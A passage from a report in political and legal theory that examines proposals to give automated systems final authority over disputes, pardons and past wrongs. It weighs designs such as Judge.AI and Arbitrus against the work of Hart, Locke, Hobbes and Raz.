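# Machines as final judges of human disputes and past wrongs: the proposals and the objections from political theory

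## What it means to judge, pardon and forgive

A machine judge is an automated system whose rulings bind the parties to a dispute, rather than advising a human judge. Some writers propose giving such a system final authority over human disputes. It would rule on what people did and decide in advance what they may do, and in the boldest proposals it would also declare old wrongs closed. Political theorists reply that deciding well does not by itself give anyone the right to decide, and that somebody must answer for a binding decision. They also worry about the power of the machine's controller, meaning any person or body able to set, change, replace or switch off the machine. Both sides often use "judging" or "settling" to cover several distinct acts as if they were one, and an argument that works for one act may fail for another.

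### Four powers

Adjudication is deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying a standard to them and issuing a binding ruling. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that its essence is that an institution assures the parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair has to be impartial and issues decisions, but owes the exhibitors no hearing, and so does not adjudicate in Fuller's sense. By the same test, a machine judge would adjudicate only if it had to consider the parties' arguments, however good its decisions were.

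Fact-finding is the power to settle what happened, and a body can have it with almost no other powers. As Murphy explains in *Technology and Transitional Justice* (2022), a truth commission is an official body that documents certain human rights violations over a set period. Some commissions can compel witnesses or grant amnesty, while others can do little more than report.

Applying a standard is the power to decide what the facts amount to under a rule, for instance whether a transfer of land was a sale or a theft. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about this, because rules use general words. Some disputes are also unsuited to being decided this way. Fuller called them polycentric, or many-centred, and gave the example of a Mrs Timken, who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more,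 so every allocation changes the case for every other. A powerful enough computer might trace all those effects. But Fuller's deeper worry was that the parties cannot participate properly, because they have no clear issue to argue about, and faster calculation does not obviously help with that.

Ruling in advance is the power to tell people, before they act, what they may do. Courts already use a modest form of this power when they issue declaratory judgments, which state the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, argues that the main function of legal procedure is to guide conduct after the judgment. People know only part of the law and the facts, the wording of rules leaves gaps, and everyone favours their own side, so even citizens who want to obey the law will disagree about what it requires. A declaratory judgment applies only to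 the parties in one case, but a machine that answered such questions for a whole population would be doing much of a legislature's work.

The remaining power is release, which means freeing someone from the guilt or the consequences of a past wrong. This report uses "absolution" as the general term for the release people ask of a machine. Release differs from a finding, since an official can pardon a thief without doubting that the theft took place.

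### Finality and accuracy

A ruling is final when no other body can review or reverse it, whether or not it is right.

The standard illustration of how a final decision can still be wrong comes from H.L.A. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (1961), a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. Players in a game can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. If they appoint an official scorer whose word is final, their own tallies no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or merely mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though recording it was an error. Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the scorer cannot be wrong because the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

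Hart's reason for accepting final rulings from people who make mistakes is that appeals have to end somewhere, and the last body in the chain will be as human as the others. Solum adds that a system that reached perfect accuracy by making each disputant spend a lifetime on fact-finding would be monstrously unfair. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that the justices are "infallible only because we are final". He thought that a higher court, if one existed, would reverse a substantial share of the Supreme Court's reversals. He also noted that a judgment usually still binds the parties if new facts emerge, apart from limited provisions for a new trial.

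American law goes furthest in separating a verdict's finality from its soundness with acquittals, which stand even if the jury reached them badly. A Georgia jury found Damian McElrath not guilty by reason of insanity of the malice murder of his mother, but guilty but mentally ill of felony murder and aggravated assault. According to SCOTUSblog, Georgia's highest court thought the findings so contradictory that the acquittal did not count as a verdict, and would have let the state retry him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024). According to Courthouse News Service's *Supreme Court says Georgia can't retry mentally ill man*, the opinion describes a jury's power to acquit as unreviewable "even for impermissible reasons".

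Accuracy and finality therefore need separate arguments. Showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes than human judges weakens one reason for reviewing its rulings, since a reviewer would find less to correct. It does not show that nobody should be able to review them, just as a perfect record does not exempt a trial judge from review by a court of appeal.

### Six ways of ending a matter

People who want an old wrong "dealt with" may be asking for any of the acts below. The acts differ in who can perform them, and each leaves in place something that another would remove.

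| Act | Who can perform it | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | A court or jury | The accused escapes punishment on that charge | What the accused in fact did |
| Pardon | Usually the head of an executive | One person's punishment or other legal penalties | The wrongness of the act, and the victim's view of it |
| Amnesty | A public authority | The legal liability of a class of people, often on conditions | The facts, and the victims' view of them |
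| Sealing of a record | A court or agency with legal power to do so | Who may see the record | The event, and other people's memory of it |
| Compensation | The wrongdoer, or a body that pays or orders payment | The victim's material position | Guilt and resentment |
| Forgiveness | The victim, on the usual view | The victim's resentment towards the wrongdoer | The judgement that the act was wrong, and any legal penalty |

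Some of the distinctions in the table are less clear in practice. An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case, which is weaker than a finding of innocence. Amnesty covers a class, but Murphy describes how perpetrators who applied for it under South Africa's post-apartheid scheme had to disclose fully the wrongs in which they were implicated and show that their motive was political. Murphy also points out that compensation ordinarily aims to put victims back where they stood before the wrong, which makes little sense where the earlier arrangement was itself deeply unjust.

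Forgiveness, unlike judgment and pardon, need not involve a public act. The entry on *Forgiveness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from justification and excuse. If a stranger treads on your foot to warn you of a pickpocket, the act was justified and there is nothing to forgive. If the stranger was pushed, you excuse him. To forgive someone is to stop holding a wrong against them while still believing they were to blame for it. Philosophers disagree about what that takes, and this report follows the common view that forgiveness is giving up justified resentment towards a wrongdoer. A victim can do this in private, and can do it after the offender has served the whole sentence, when a pardon would have no punishment left to lift. A president can also pardon someone whose victim never forgives them, and the victim may have no say in the pardon.

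Philosophers disagree about who has standing to forgive, that is, who is in a position to do it. A public authority's power to pardon does not obviously give it the power to forgive.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce binding decisions. In a second sense, which the sociologist Max Weber made influential, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority. *Political Legitimacy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010), calls the first concept normative and the second descriptive. Weber's concept is more clearly called "perceived legitimacy", and it is the kind that surveys and experiments can measure. If a poll found that most people would accept a machine's verdicts, that would be evidence about their beliefs, and a defender of the machine would still have to show that those beliefs are justified.

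Legitimacy also differs from correctness, though philosophers disagree about how much. Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just social order and still be illegitimate if it does so in the wrong way. John Rawls held that legitimate institutions can be unjust, but that just institutions are always legitimate. On Pettit's view, a record of good outcomes could never settle whether a machine has the right to rule. On Rawls's view, the machine's defenders could establish that right by showing that the institution as a whole is just, which is a larger claim than that its verdicts are correct.

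The accurate application of legitimate law cannot explain why a wrong judgment binds, and some judgments will always be wrong. Solum therefore asks why a losing party who has good grounds for thinking the court mistaken should comply anyway, which he calls the hard question. His answer is that the party had a meaningful opportunity to take part in a process that struck a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. Some answer of this sort is hard to do without in human courts, because they inevitably make errors. Much of the disagreement over machine judges is about whether it would still be needed if the judge made none.

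*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose those consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot, but they still get results because a parliament will act on what they expose. Transparency alone is not enough, since publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it or answer for it. A machine that printed its full reasoning beside every verdict would be transparent, but that would not settle who, if anyone, was accountable.

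People can be held accountable for their decisions even when those decisions are final. For example, a cricket league may question its scorer at the end of the season and dismiss him, but every score he recorded will still stand.

### The village land

An invented case will help keep these distinctions clear. Thirty years ago a state seized a village's farmland, moved the families off it and settled other people there. The villagers' descendants want the land back. The present occupants had no part in the seizure and have built houses and planted orchards. Some of the officials who signed the orders are still alive. Neither the descendants nor the occupants trust the state's courts, and they have some reason not to. Murphy argues that the usual argument for letting a state deal with wrongdoing is that it is impartial between the parties, and that this argument fails when state officials did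 the wrong. So the descendants, the occupants and the state agree to let a machine decide who owns the land, what is owed, and whether the matter is closed.

Deciding who owns land requires finding facts (what the old deeds covered, whether anyone was paid) and applying a standard, and the standard is the harder part. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended a "supersession thesis", which Harrison (2021) sets out in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*. It holds that circumstances can change so that the demands of present justice override those arising from an old injustice. Waldron developed the thesis with wrongly taken Maori land in New Zealand in mind. He writes in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that a situation that was unjust when it came about may later coincide with what justice requires. A machine could have every fact about the seizure and still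 need a rule on whether it matters that other people have had houses on the land for thirty years. Its answer would also be a ruling in advance, because it would determine who may plough, fence or sell the land in future.

Deciding what is owed again requires both fact-finding and a standard. The fact-finding now includes estimating what would have happened otherwise, such as what the families would have earned had they stayed. The standard has to set the baseline. If women in the old village could not own land, restoring the old position would also restore that bar. The problem also partly resembles that of Mrs Timken's paintings, because giving the field with the well to one family makes every neighbouring plot worth less to the others.

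Of the questions put to the machine, whether the matter is closed has the most possible meanings. "Closed" may mean that the machine's ruling is final, so no court will reopen it. It may mean that nobody can bring a new claim, not even a cousin abroad who never signed the agreement or children not yet born, which is a ruling in advance. It may mean that the surviving officials will not face trial, which is an amnesty, or that the descendants should no longer hold the seizure against the state, which is forgiveness. Amnesty and forgiveness both fall under the power of release, and a "yes" from the machine would not show which of them it had granted.

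### A machine that never errs

One way to test an objection to machine judges is to ask whether it would still hold if the machine made no mistakes, so that every fact it found was true and every ruling was the one the standard requires. The complaint that a system misreads old deeds, or treats one ethnic group more harshly than the law allows, would not. It may be decisive against a machine in use today, but it is about error, so it weakens as machines improve. The complaint that nobody gave the machine a right to rule might still hold, because it does not depend on error.

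Supposing that the machine never errs grants a great deal, though less than it may seem to. Such a machine need not know everything. If the village archive burned down, its correct ruling on some plots may be that the evidence does not show who held them. It also needs a standard to be right about. If neither the law nor the parties have settled whether long occupation defeats an old title, the machine is exercising what Hart calls scorer's discretion on that point, and calling it infallible there means nothing. Even when the machine is right, the losers may not be able to tell. The descendants may have their grandparents' word against the machine's finding, and they then face Solum's hard question even though the finding is true. Release raises a different difficulty, because forgiving is not a finding. The machine might establish without error that the descendants have good reason to forgive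 the state, but their actually forgiving it would be a further fact, which on the usual view only they could bring about.

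## What has been proposed, and the argument for it

The hope of ending disputes by a method that cannot err is much older than the computer. In the late seventeenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to construct a symbolic language so exact that reasoning in it would be a kind of arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed would then have no more need to argue than two accountants, and would pick up their pens and say "let us calculate". Because they would do the calculation themselves and could check each other's work, neither would have to submit to a ruling. Later writers also hoped for a correct answer, but they gave the calculation to a machine, whose workings the parties may be unable to follow, and most also wanted the answer to be binding.

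### A judge that persuades

The American law professor Anthony D'Amato asked the modern version of the question in a 1977 article, *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* He quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that no computer program of the time was adequate for psychiatric use, but that one could say the same of some human psychotherapists. On that view, a machine only has to do as well as the people who hold the job now.

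In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh proposes comparing programs with people through what he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and ten experts grade the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It is compared with the people it would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court has to match experienced appellate judges, while one meant for a trial court faces a lower standard. Volokh does not care how the program reaches its answers, but he expects it to write opinions explaining them, because he thinks bare results would lack credibility.

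For questions of law, the experts in Volokh's test grade arguments by how persuasive they are. He reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs could write the best argument for each possible result in a case and then choose the most persuasive. If that argument persuades the experts, they have in effect concluded that the result is correct. Volokh expects this link between writing briefs and judging to be the most controversial claim in his article. He gives fact-finding a separate test, which seems wise, since a persuasive account of who fired a gun may still be false.

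A program that passes would gain power in stages. Courts would first use it as an interpreter, and lawyers would use it to write briefs. Later it would draft opinions for judges to approve. If judges kept adopting its drafts, Volokh would let it make the decisions itself, much as a law firm makes a trusted associate a partner. He calls this the "AI Promotion" and would extend it to jurors and eventually to the judges who develop the law. He accepts that the change would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions, and he regards hacking and exploitable glitches as the serious practical dangers.

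The analogy with promotion leaves out the fact that judges could still refuse the program's drafts while it was earning its record. Promotion removes that check, so the record cannot show how the program would perform afterwards. Even if the program deserves promotion, its decisions need not be final. The persuasion test is also limited by its graders' judgment. If the ten experts share a mistaken view of the law, a program that shares it will persuade them.

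Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer at the American firm Jenner & Block, thinks language models already meet the necessary standard. In a June 2024 newsletter post, quoted in Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, he reports asking Anthropic's model Claude to decide Supreme Court cases. He concluded that "Claude consistently decides cases correctly", although nobody had specially trained it on case law. According to Kieffaber, Claude gave many of the same answers as the Court, and where they differed, its answers compared well with the Court's.

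The word "correctly" is ambiguous here. If it means agreeing with the Court, every disagreement counts as a mistake. If it means that a good lawyer finds the answer convincing, then Unikowsky was the only evaluator in his version of Volokh's test, and he knew which answers came from the machine. Lower courts have also settled most of the facts before a case reaches the Supreme Court, so success there shows little about the ability to find facts. Independent researchers have since run more controlled experiments. Even if Unikowsky is right about the quality of the machine's decisions, that doesn't settle who should have the power to decide.

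### Judge.AI

Jack Kieffaber, who graduated from Harvard Law School in 2023, offers the most complete design. He asks readers to imagine a new democratic republic in 2030. Human legislators write its statutes, and a single state-sponsored language model, Judge.AI, applies them to the facts of every case. Before acting, a citizen can type in what he plans to do and learn whether it is legal and why. The model will give the same answer if he goes ahead and the state prosecutes him. There are no human judges, and eventually there are hardly any lawyers, because anyone can get a definitive answer for free. Kieffaber stipulates that the model is neutral and interprets words with perfect accuracy, which makes it close to a machine that never errs. When readers object that it would make mistakes, he replies that they are rejecting the premise of the hypothetical.

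Kieffaber addresses his argument to textualists, the lawyers and judges who hold that a court should apply the words of a statute regardless of its purpose or fairness. He argues that predictability is the only real aim of textualism, and that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any existing legal system. He concludes that an honest textualist has to call the imagined republic a utopia.

Most of Kieffaber's argument defends the first premise, because textualists usually give other reasons for their method as well. Some say that it respects democracy. Kieffaber answers that a majority can enact anything, so democracy cannot aim at goodness or freedom, and he thinks that only predictability is left. Others appeal to legitimacy, which Kieffaber, following the political scientist Seymour Lipset, defines as a political system's capacity to maintain the belief that its institutions are the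 proper ones. He argues that people want the law to be legitimate so that others will obey it, and that they want obedience because lawlessness is random and therefore frightening. In his account, both the state and a warlord kill people, but the state does so only in circumstances that a citizen can foresee.

This reduction depends heavily on Lipset's definition, which concerns perceived legitimacy. Kieffaber briefly considers a normative version and dismisses it on the ground that people either like the courts or they do not. His definition therefore excludes the question of whether Judge.AI would have a right to rule. The reduction does not obviously cover the reasoning of a textualist who thinks judges should stick to the text because only elected legislators have the right to make law.

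The second premise is easier to accept. Kieffaber traces unpredictability in law to bias, error and indeterminacy, meaning questions that the words of a statute do not answer. A country with one judge would avoid much of this unpredictability, since people would learn how that judge read the law. But a human judge's bias and mistakes would be intolerable in that role, and one person could not hear every case. A machine could hear them all, and it would decide cases the same way in Delaware as in Wyoming.

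Kieffaber says he does not mind how the machine answers indeterminate questions: "heck, it could flip a coin". It must only pick an answer, announce it before anyone acts and not change it afterwards. Judge.AI has what Hart called scorer's discretion on these questions, because there is no rule for it to get wrong. Kieffaber goes further and says that the machine could decide every case by any method, including a coin flip, and still serve the public will better than the present system. His argument therefore requires the machine to be consistent and give advance notice, but not to be wiser or more accurate than a human judge.

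Advance notice is the most unusual part of the design. American federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, which state the law outside a live dispute. Kieffaber traces this refusal to a 1793 letter in which the justices declined to answer legal questions from President Washington's administration. He thinks the refusal makes sense for many fallible courts, which would choose the questions they liked and contradict one another, but that a single machine answering everybody would avoid both problems.

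The guarantee holds only if the citizen types in the correct facts, though. Suppose a farmer asks whether he may sell his cow, and Judge.AI says yes. If a jury later finds that the cow belonged to his neighbour, the answer does not protect him. Kieffaber leaves fact-finding largely to people. Juries could continue to find the facts and enter them into the machine, because he doubts that it could reliably tell when a witness is lying and suspects that cross-examination is better left to humans. But he also regards juries as unpredictable. As a remedy, he suggests a virtual world that people enter through brain implants, where a computer records everything they do. He calls this idea "pure futurism". Connected to Judge.AI, the virtual world would give the state complete knowledge of both the facts and the law. Perfect predictability seems to require something like that degree of surveillance.

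Judge.AI would also abolish case law. In the United States, much of the law of contracts and accidents is common law, which judges have built up case by case. Kieffaber would have the legislature write the best principles of common law into statutes and then abandon the rest. Past rulings would have no force, because a machine that read the statute correctly each time would not need precedent. He concedes that common law may well be better law, since judges correct it with the benefit of hindsight. He predicts a "culture of amendment", in which citizens who dislike one of the machine's answers petition the legislature to change the statute, and the answer stands until the legislature acts. Legislators could no longer rely on courts to fix their drafting.

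The machine's rulings would be nearly final. Kieffaber sees no use for courts of appeal when the machine can check its own work twice in a second. He keeps a human body to catch glitches, but the standard for intervening would be so high that any error not caused by a bug would remain law. He also takes seriously the danger that whoever builds and maintains the machine could come to dominate the state. He replies that language models are hard to rig, and that if someone can rig them, the republic will need new checks and balances against "ambitious IT departments", though he does not design those checks.

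Kieffaber also responds to moral objections. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean is sentenced to five years in prison for stealing bread to feed his family, and Judge.AI would impose the same sentence if the statute required it. Kieffaber responds that mercy is unpredictable, and that hoping for it may tempt a sympathetic thief to steal. Another objection draws on the film *Cape Fear*, whose villain has learned exactly how far he can terrorise a man without breaking the law. Judge.AI would let anyone find that limit, and a company could submit thousands of shady schemes until it ruled one legal. Kieffaber says that such people would show the legislature which loopholes to close, but admits that their victims would suffer in the meantime.

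Kieffaber argues that no textualist can think Judge.AI is bad, but he does not claim to have shown that it is good. The late Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, said that a judge in Nazi Germany would have to resign. Kieffaber observes that Judge.AI would not resign and would apply a duly enacted law ordering the Holocaust. A reader who wants more from law than predictability can therefore accept his argument and still reject the machine. The design also does not include a way to release people from punishment. Kieffaber leaves the executive roughly as it is in America today, so any power to pardon would presumably stay with a human president.

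In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie expect more data and better methods of prediction to remove practically all uncertainty about the law, so that anyone could find out at once how the law applies to them. Forecasts of court decisions would bind nobody, and courts could continue to sit. But if the forecasts were good enough, most people would act on them and few disputes would reach a judge. The forecaster would then guide conduct much as Judge.AI does, but would hold no office and issue no ruling that anyone could appeal.

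### Arbitrus

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes Arbitrus, a product that applies the idea to private arbitration. Kimo Gandall and Kenny McLaren are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which owns the product. The article is partly legal scholarship and partly a sales pitch.

In arbitration the parties agree, often in a contract signed long before any dispute, that a private arbitrator will decide in place of a court. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act makes courts enforce such agreements. Courts also let most awards stand. As Gandall and his co-authors point out, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that an award must stand if the arbitrator was "even arguably" interpreting the contract, even if a judge disagrees with the interpretation. If a machine takes over the arbitrator's role, its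 decisions are therefore close to final without any new law.

Contracts also avoid a practical problem with Judge.AI, which would require a whole country to rebuild its legal system around one model. A contract can bind as few as two people. The article calls it "a small country", whose citizens agreed to its constitution and can drop the machine if they dislike it. That description fits two companies negotiating as equals better than a customer who clicks "accept" on a website. The article half concedes this in a footnote, which notes that a dominant company could choose the machine with little input from anyone else and calls this "a dictatorship that doesn't require force".

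They expect small beginnings to lead to what they call the Arbitration State. More and more speech, trade and employment takes place on private platforms, which can put arbitration clauses in their terms. Cheap automated arbitration would gradually take over much of what public courts now do. The government would keep a smaller role, perhaps small enough for a machine to fill once it had been trained on billions of private disputes. Nobody would vote for this change at any stage, and customers would have consented only to clauses in contracts, which is much less than consenting to a new form of government.

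The main commercial claim for Arbitrus is that it cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. The higher figure is the supposed average for a large company's arbitration, excluding lawyers' fees, and the paper cites an arbitration body's fee schedule to support it. A schedule alone cannot establish an average, because it shows only what a case may cost. For smaller claims, the paper gives the example of an efficient arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends 21 hours on a $75,000 dispute, for a total of $10,500. It says Arbitrus could do the work for half that, which would be a real saving but far less than the 90% in the main claim.

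The parties submit written arguments and evidence, then answer written questions. Several statistical models, called classifiers, each predict an outcome: a win for the claimant, a win for the respondent, a partial award, or dismissal or some other result. The system weights each prediction by the classifier's past accuracy and adopts the most probable result. Once it has a result, other software searches for relevant cases and language models write an opinion explaining the decision. Human judges also sometimes decide before working out their reasons, and the classifiers do receive the parties' arguments. But the opinion does not explain why the classifiers made their predictions, so a losing party who reads it learns how the result can be defended and may not learn what produced it.

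Arbitrus is not yet fully automatic. A person confirms any decision to end a case early, reviews the sum awarded and checks the first few arbitrations for each new client, and the losing party has a narrow right of appeal to humans. Gandall and colleagues say that the company can phase out the general checks and the appeals as the machine proves reliable. They do not offer rulings in advance, because privately telling one party how the arbitrator would decide might breach the Act's rule against partiality.

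To show that the system works, the company had it decide 100 invented disputes. A language model wrote the briefs for both sides. Researchers then graded each opinion by hand for three faults: inventing a fact or a case, failing to resolve the issues, and resting on irrelevant law. They found no invented facts or cases and no unresolved issues, but two opinions included a precedent that did not fit.

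The researchers checked whether each opinion was legally sufficient. They accepted a ruling as grounded even if it was not the best answer to the dispute, and they say that working out the best answer would take considerably more research, if it is possible at all. No human arbitrator decided the same disputes, so the test cannot support the article's claim that Arbitrus "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now". The researchers suggest comparing Arbitrus with human arbitrators in a future study. The underlying models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Much stronger models now exist, so a current version would probably write better opinions, but it would still need a better test.

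The grading looks generous even by its own standards. In one sample opinion, Arbitrus lets an insurer refuse to pay for a factory fire because the owner had neglected maintenance. It relies on a precedent about whether a state guarantee scheme covered an insolvent insurer's policy, yet the graders accepted the precedent as relevant. Another opinion begins by ruling against a mining company for breaking environmental rules but ends by concluding that the company should lose if it cannot show that it complied, which leaves the central question of whether it complied undecided.

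Respondents won 66 of the 100 disputes, including 10 of the 12 insurance cases. The authors acknowledge that this could indicate a structural bias, but think it more likely that respondents had the better legal arguments. Because the disputes were invented and there was no independent view of who should have won, the results do not show which explanation is right. Real cases from arbitration services already in use would provide better evidence.

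### A judge for everyone

Outside the law journals, people propose machine judges for much larger disputes. In *Personal future thoughts*, Solar and DavidCooper debate one such proposal on a forum for operating system developers. DavidCooper wants an impartial machine to settle the grievances that lead to wars, so that nobody will need weapons or armies. He argues that humanity has never had a fully impartial and intelligent judge, but will have one before long. He compares the machine to a calculator, which adds up a bill without favouring the buyer or the seller.

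DavidCooper's machine would need wide powers. It would establish facts partly by rating people's reliability, using their opinions of one another and its own observations of their behaviour. It would also supply the moral standard for its judgments, because he believes that morality is universal and amounts to minimising harm. The machine would settle old quarrels by deciding who was right and punishing the guilty, without forgiving anyone. Most people would accept its judgments and move on, while the worst offenders, many of them members of governments, would go to prison for life.

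DavidCooper includes safeguards that Kieffaber leaves out. Anyone could inspect the software, and several independently designed systems would judge the same matters so people could compare the results. The public would hand over control only after the machines had shown that they did the job well.

The other members are not convinced. Solar replies that people with money and power will build such machines, and that an impartial judge would do little to remove the causes of conflict. He doubts that a state would pay for three separate systems of decent quality. He also argues that if the appeal court runs the same software as the trial court, appeals will almost never change the result, and the state will end up abolishing them. Another member expects somebody to tamper with the machine sooner or later because there is so much to gain. He adds that people know a human judge may be corrupt,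 but many would assume the machine was perfect.

Most of these replies concern practical problems, but the calculator comparison also has a weakness that good engineering would not fix. A calculator can settle a dispute over a bill because both people already accept the rules of addition. Nations in a border dispute often disagree about whether conquest, ancient settlement or the wishes of the present inhabitants should count, and an impartial machine would still need a rule for choosing among them. "Minimise harm" is one possible rule, but a nation could reject it without making any error in calculation.

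Jon Huer, a retired professor, goes further in a column for the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a Massachusetts newspaper. He imagines an artificial superintelligence that puts the whole human species on trial and acts as judge, jury and executioner. It has read every book, has none of humanity's prejudices, and cannot be bribed or deceived. Huer thinks such a machine would rule more wisely than King Solomon, and that people left to govern themselves will destroy the planet through war or pollution. If it decides to banish humanity from the Earth, he writes, "we should humbly accept the punishment". The column is playful in places, and Huer ends it by musing that he could be happy under such a ruler.

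Of the proposals described here, only Huer's combines judgement of everyone with something like absolution, which he calls "redemption". If people promise to be good and then keep that promise, the machine lets them live in peace with other creatures. This is closer to a suspended sentence than to forgiveness, because the machine withholds punishment on condition of good conduct and the offer does not remove people's guilt for what they have already done. The victims of past massacres, which Huer counts among humanity's crimes, have no part in the agreement.

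| Proposal | Powers that pass to the machine | Is its ruling final? |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's calculation | None, since the disputants calculate for themselves | No, either side can redo the sum |
| Judge that passes the persuasion test | Applying a standard, and fact-finding after a separate test | Only if it sits on the highest court |
| Judge.AI | Applying a standard and ruling in advance | Yes, apart from a check for glitches |
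| Legal singularity | None formally, though forecasts do the work of advance rulings | No, a forecast binds nobody |
| Arbitrus | Fact-finding and applying a standard, with some human checks | Very nearly, because courts seldom overturn awards |
| Machine to end wars | Fact-finding, and both choosing and applying the standard | Not stated, though several systems check one another |
| Trial of humanity | All four, with release only as a conditional reprieve | Yes |

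### The shared argument

The writers who want a machine to have the last word differ in style and ambition, but they rely on much the same argument:

1. Human judges are biased, slow and inconsistent.
2. A machine could judge better than they do.
3. Disputes need an end, so some ruling has to be the last one.
4. Therefore the machine should have the last word.

Few people would deny the first premise outright. Experiments can test the second, which is about what machines can do, provided that "better" keeps the same meaning throughout. For Volokh it means at least as persuasive as the average judge, for DavidCooper it means impartial, and Arbitrus is supposed to be cheaper as well. Judge.AI is better in the sense of being more predictable, but a machine can be predictable without judging well. Evidence that a machine is better in one of these ways doesn't show that it is better in the others.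 The third premise is Hart's point that appeals have to stop somewhere.

The disputed step is from "better" to "should have the last word". The third premise requires only that someone's ruling be final. A machine could decide every case first while a human court kept the power to reverse its rulings, and disputes would still end. The argument therefore needs a further premise that whoever judges best is entitled to make the final ruling.

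The proposals mostly rely on something else to fill the gap. Volokh relies on a record of persuading human experts. Kieffaber appeals to commitments he thinks textualists already have, and leaves writing the law to an elected legislature. DavidCooper expects the public to come to trust the machine, and Huer thinks humanity has forfeited the right to object.

Arbitrus relies on consent, which may be the strongest of these substitutes but has the least to do with good judgement. If two companies freely agree to accept its award, that agreement gives the loser a reason to comply, even if a human arbitrator would have done the job equally well. It gives no reason to anyone who never agreed. If the machine never erred, the second premise would be certain, but the argument would still lack the missing premise.

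## Political theory on whether better judgement gives a right to rule

The case for machine judges lacks a premise connecting good judgement with the right to make the final ruling. Political philosophers have argued about such a premise for centuries, usually with kings, priests or experts in mind, and two of them offer arguments that help defenders of machine judges. Thomas Hobbes thought that people in a dispute need an arbitrator even if nobody can prove that the arbitrator is right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that someone who helps others act on reasons they already have can acquire authority over them.

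### Hobbes and Locke on the last judge

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), describes reasoning as a kind of arithmetic that adds and subtracts the consequences of words. Leibniz held a similar view and hoped that calculation would end disputes. Hobbes drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that even professors of arithmetic get sums wrong and that many people's approval does not make a sum right. So when two people disagree about an account, they must agree to treat some arbitrator's reason as right reason, or else come to blows or leave the matter undecided. He scorns people who demand that "right reason" be the judge, because they usually mean their own. He compares them to card players who know which suit is trumps but keep trying to use their longest suit as trumps instead.

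In the next chapter Hobbes extends the point from sums to values. He thinks that people call whatever they desire "good", and that nothing in the objects supplies a common rule. Where there is a state, whoever represents the state sets the rule. Otherwise the disputants can agree on an arbitrator to set it, so the arbitrator supplies the standard as well as the answer.

A machine could serve as the arbitrator even if it judged no better than a person. In the case of the village land, the descendants and the occupants give different accounts of the seizure and have different ideas of fairness, and any arbitrator they both accept would save them from fighting. But the same reasoning would support using a bishop, a retired judge from abroad or a coin toss. An infallible machine would be the natural "right reason" that Hobbes thought was missing, but descendants who had reached a different answer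 would still need to be persuaded that it was infallible.

John Locke thought people are bad judges in their own cases. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he gave the lack of a known and impartial judge as one of the main reasons for having a government. But he did not think the solution was a ruler whom nobody could judge. If such a ruler wrongs a subject, the two have no common judge above them, so they are still in the state of nature, the condition of people without a government. Locke added that an absolute ruler is still a man, with the same passions as other people and far more power.

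Part of Locke's objection does not apply to a machine that wants no land and has no relatives in the village. But if the descendants come to believe that it has stopped applying the agreed standard, and the machine also rules on that complaint, it is judging its own case. A follower of Hobbes could reply with Hart's point that appeals have to stop somewhere. Locke avoids that problem because he does not add another court. He says that "the people shall be judge" of whether rulers have betrayed their trust, meaning that those who gave the power may take it back.

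On this view, somebody must be able to remove the machine from office, even if nobody can reverse its individual rulings. If the machine never erred, nobody would have good reason to complain about its judgement, but people would still need a way to know that it never erred. A power of removal also does little harm if there is never a reason to use it. Who should hold that power depends on how control of the system affects political freedom, which is a separate problem.

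### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is the most developed theory on which good judgement can help give someone authority. The theory concerns practical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. A practical authority's directive is a reason to do something, whereas a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something.

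The central condition is the normal justification thesis. One person has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *The Service Conception* (2017) pairs this with an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A dependence thesis adds that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to their recipients. Raz's model case is an arbitrator, who weighs the considerations that the two parties already had. The award then replaces those considerations in deciding what each party should do, an effect Raz calls pre-emption. A party who reopens the question whenever he dislikes the answer has therefore not accepted the arbitrator's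 authority.

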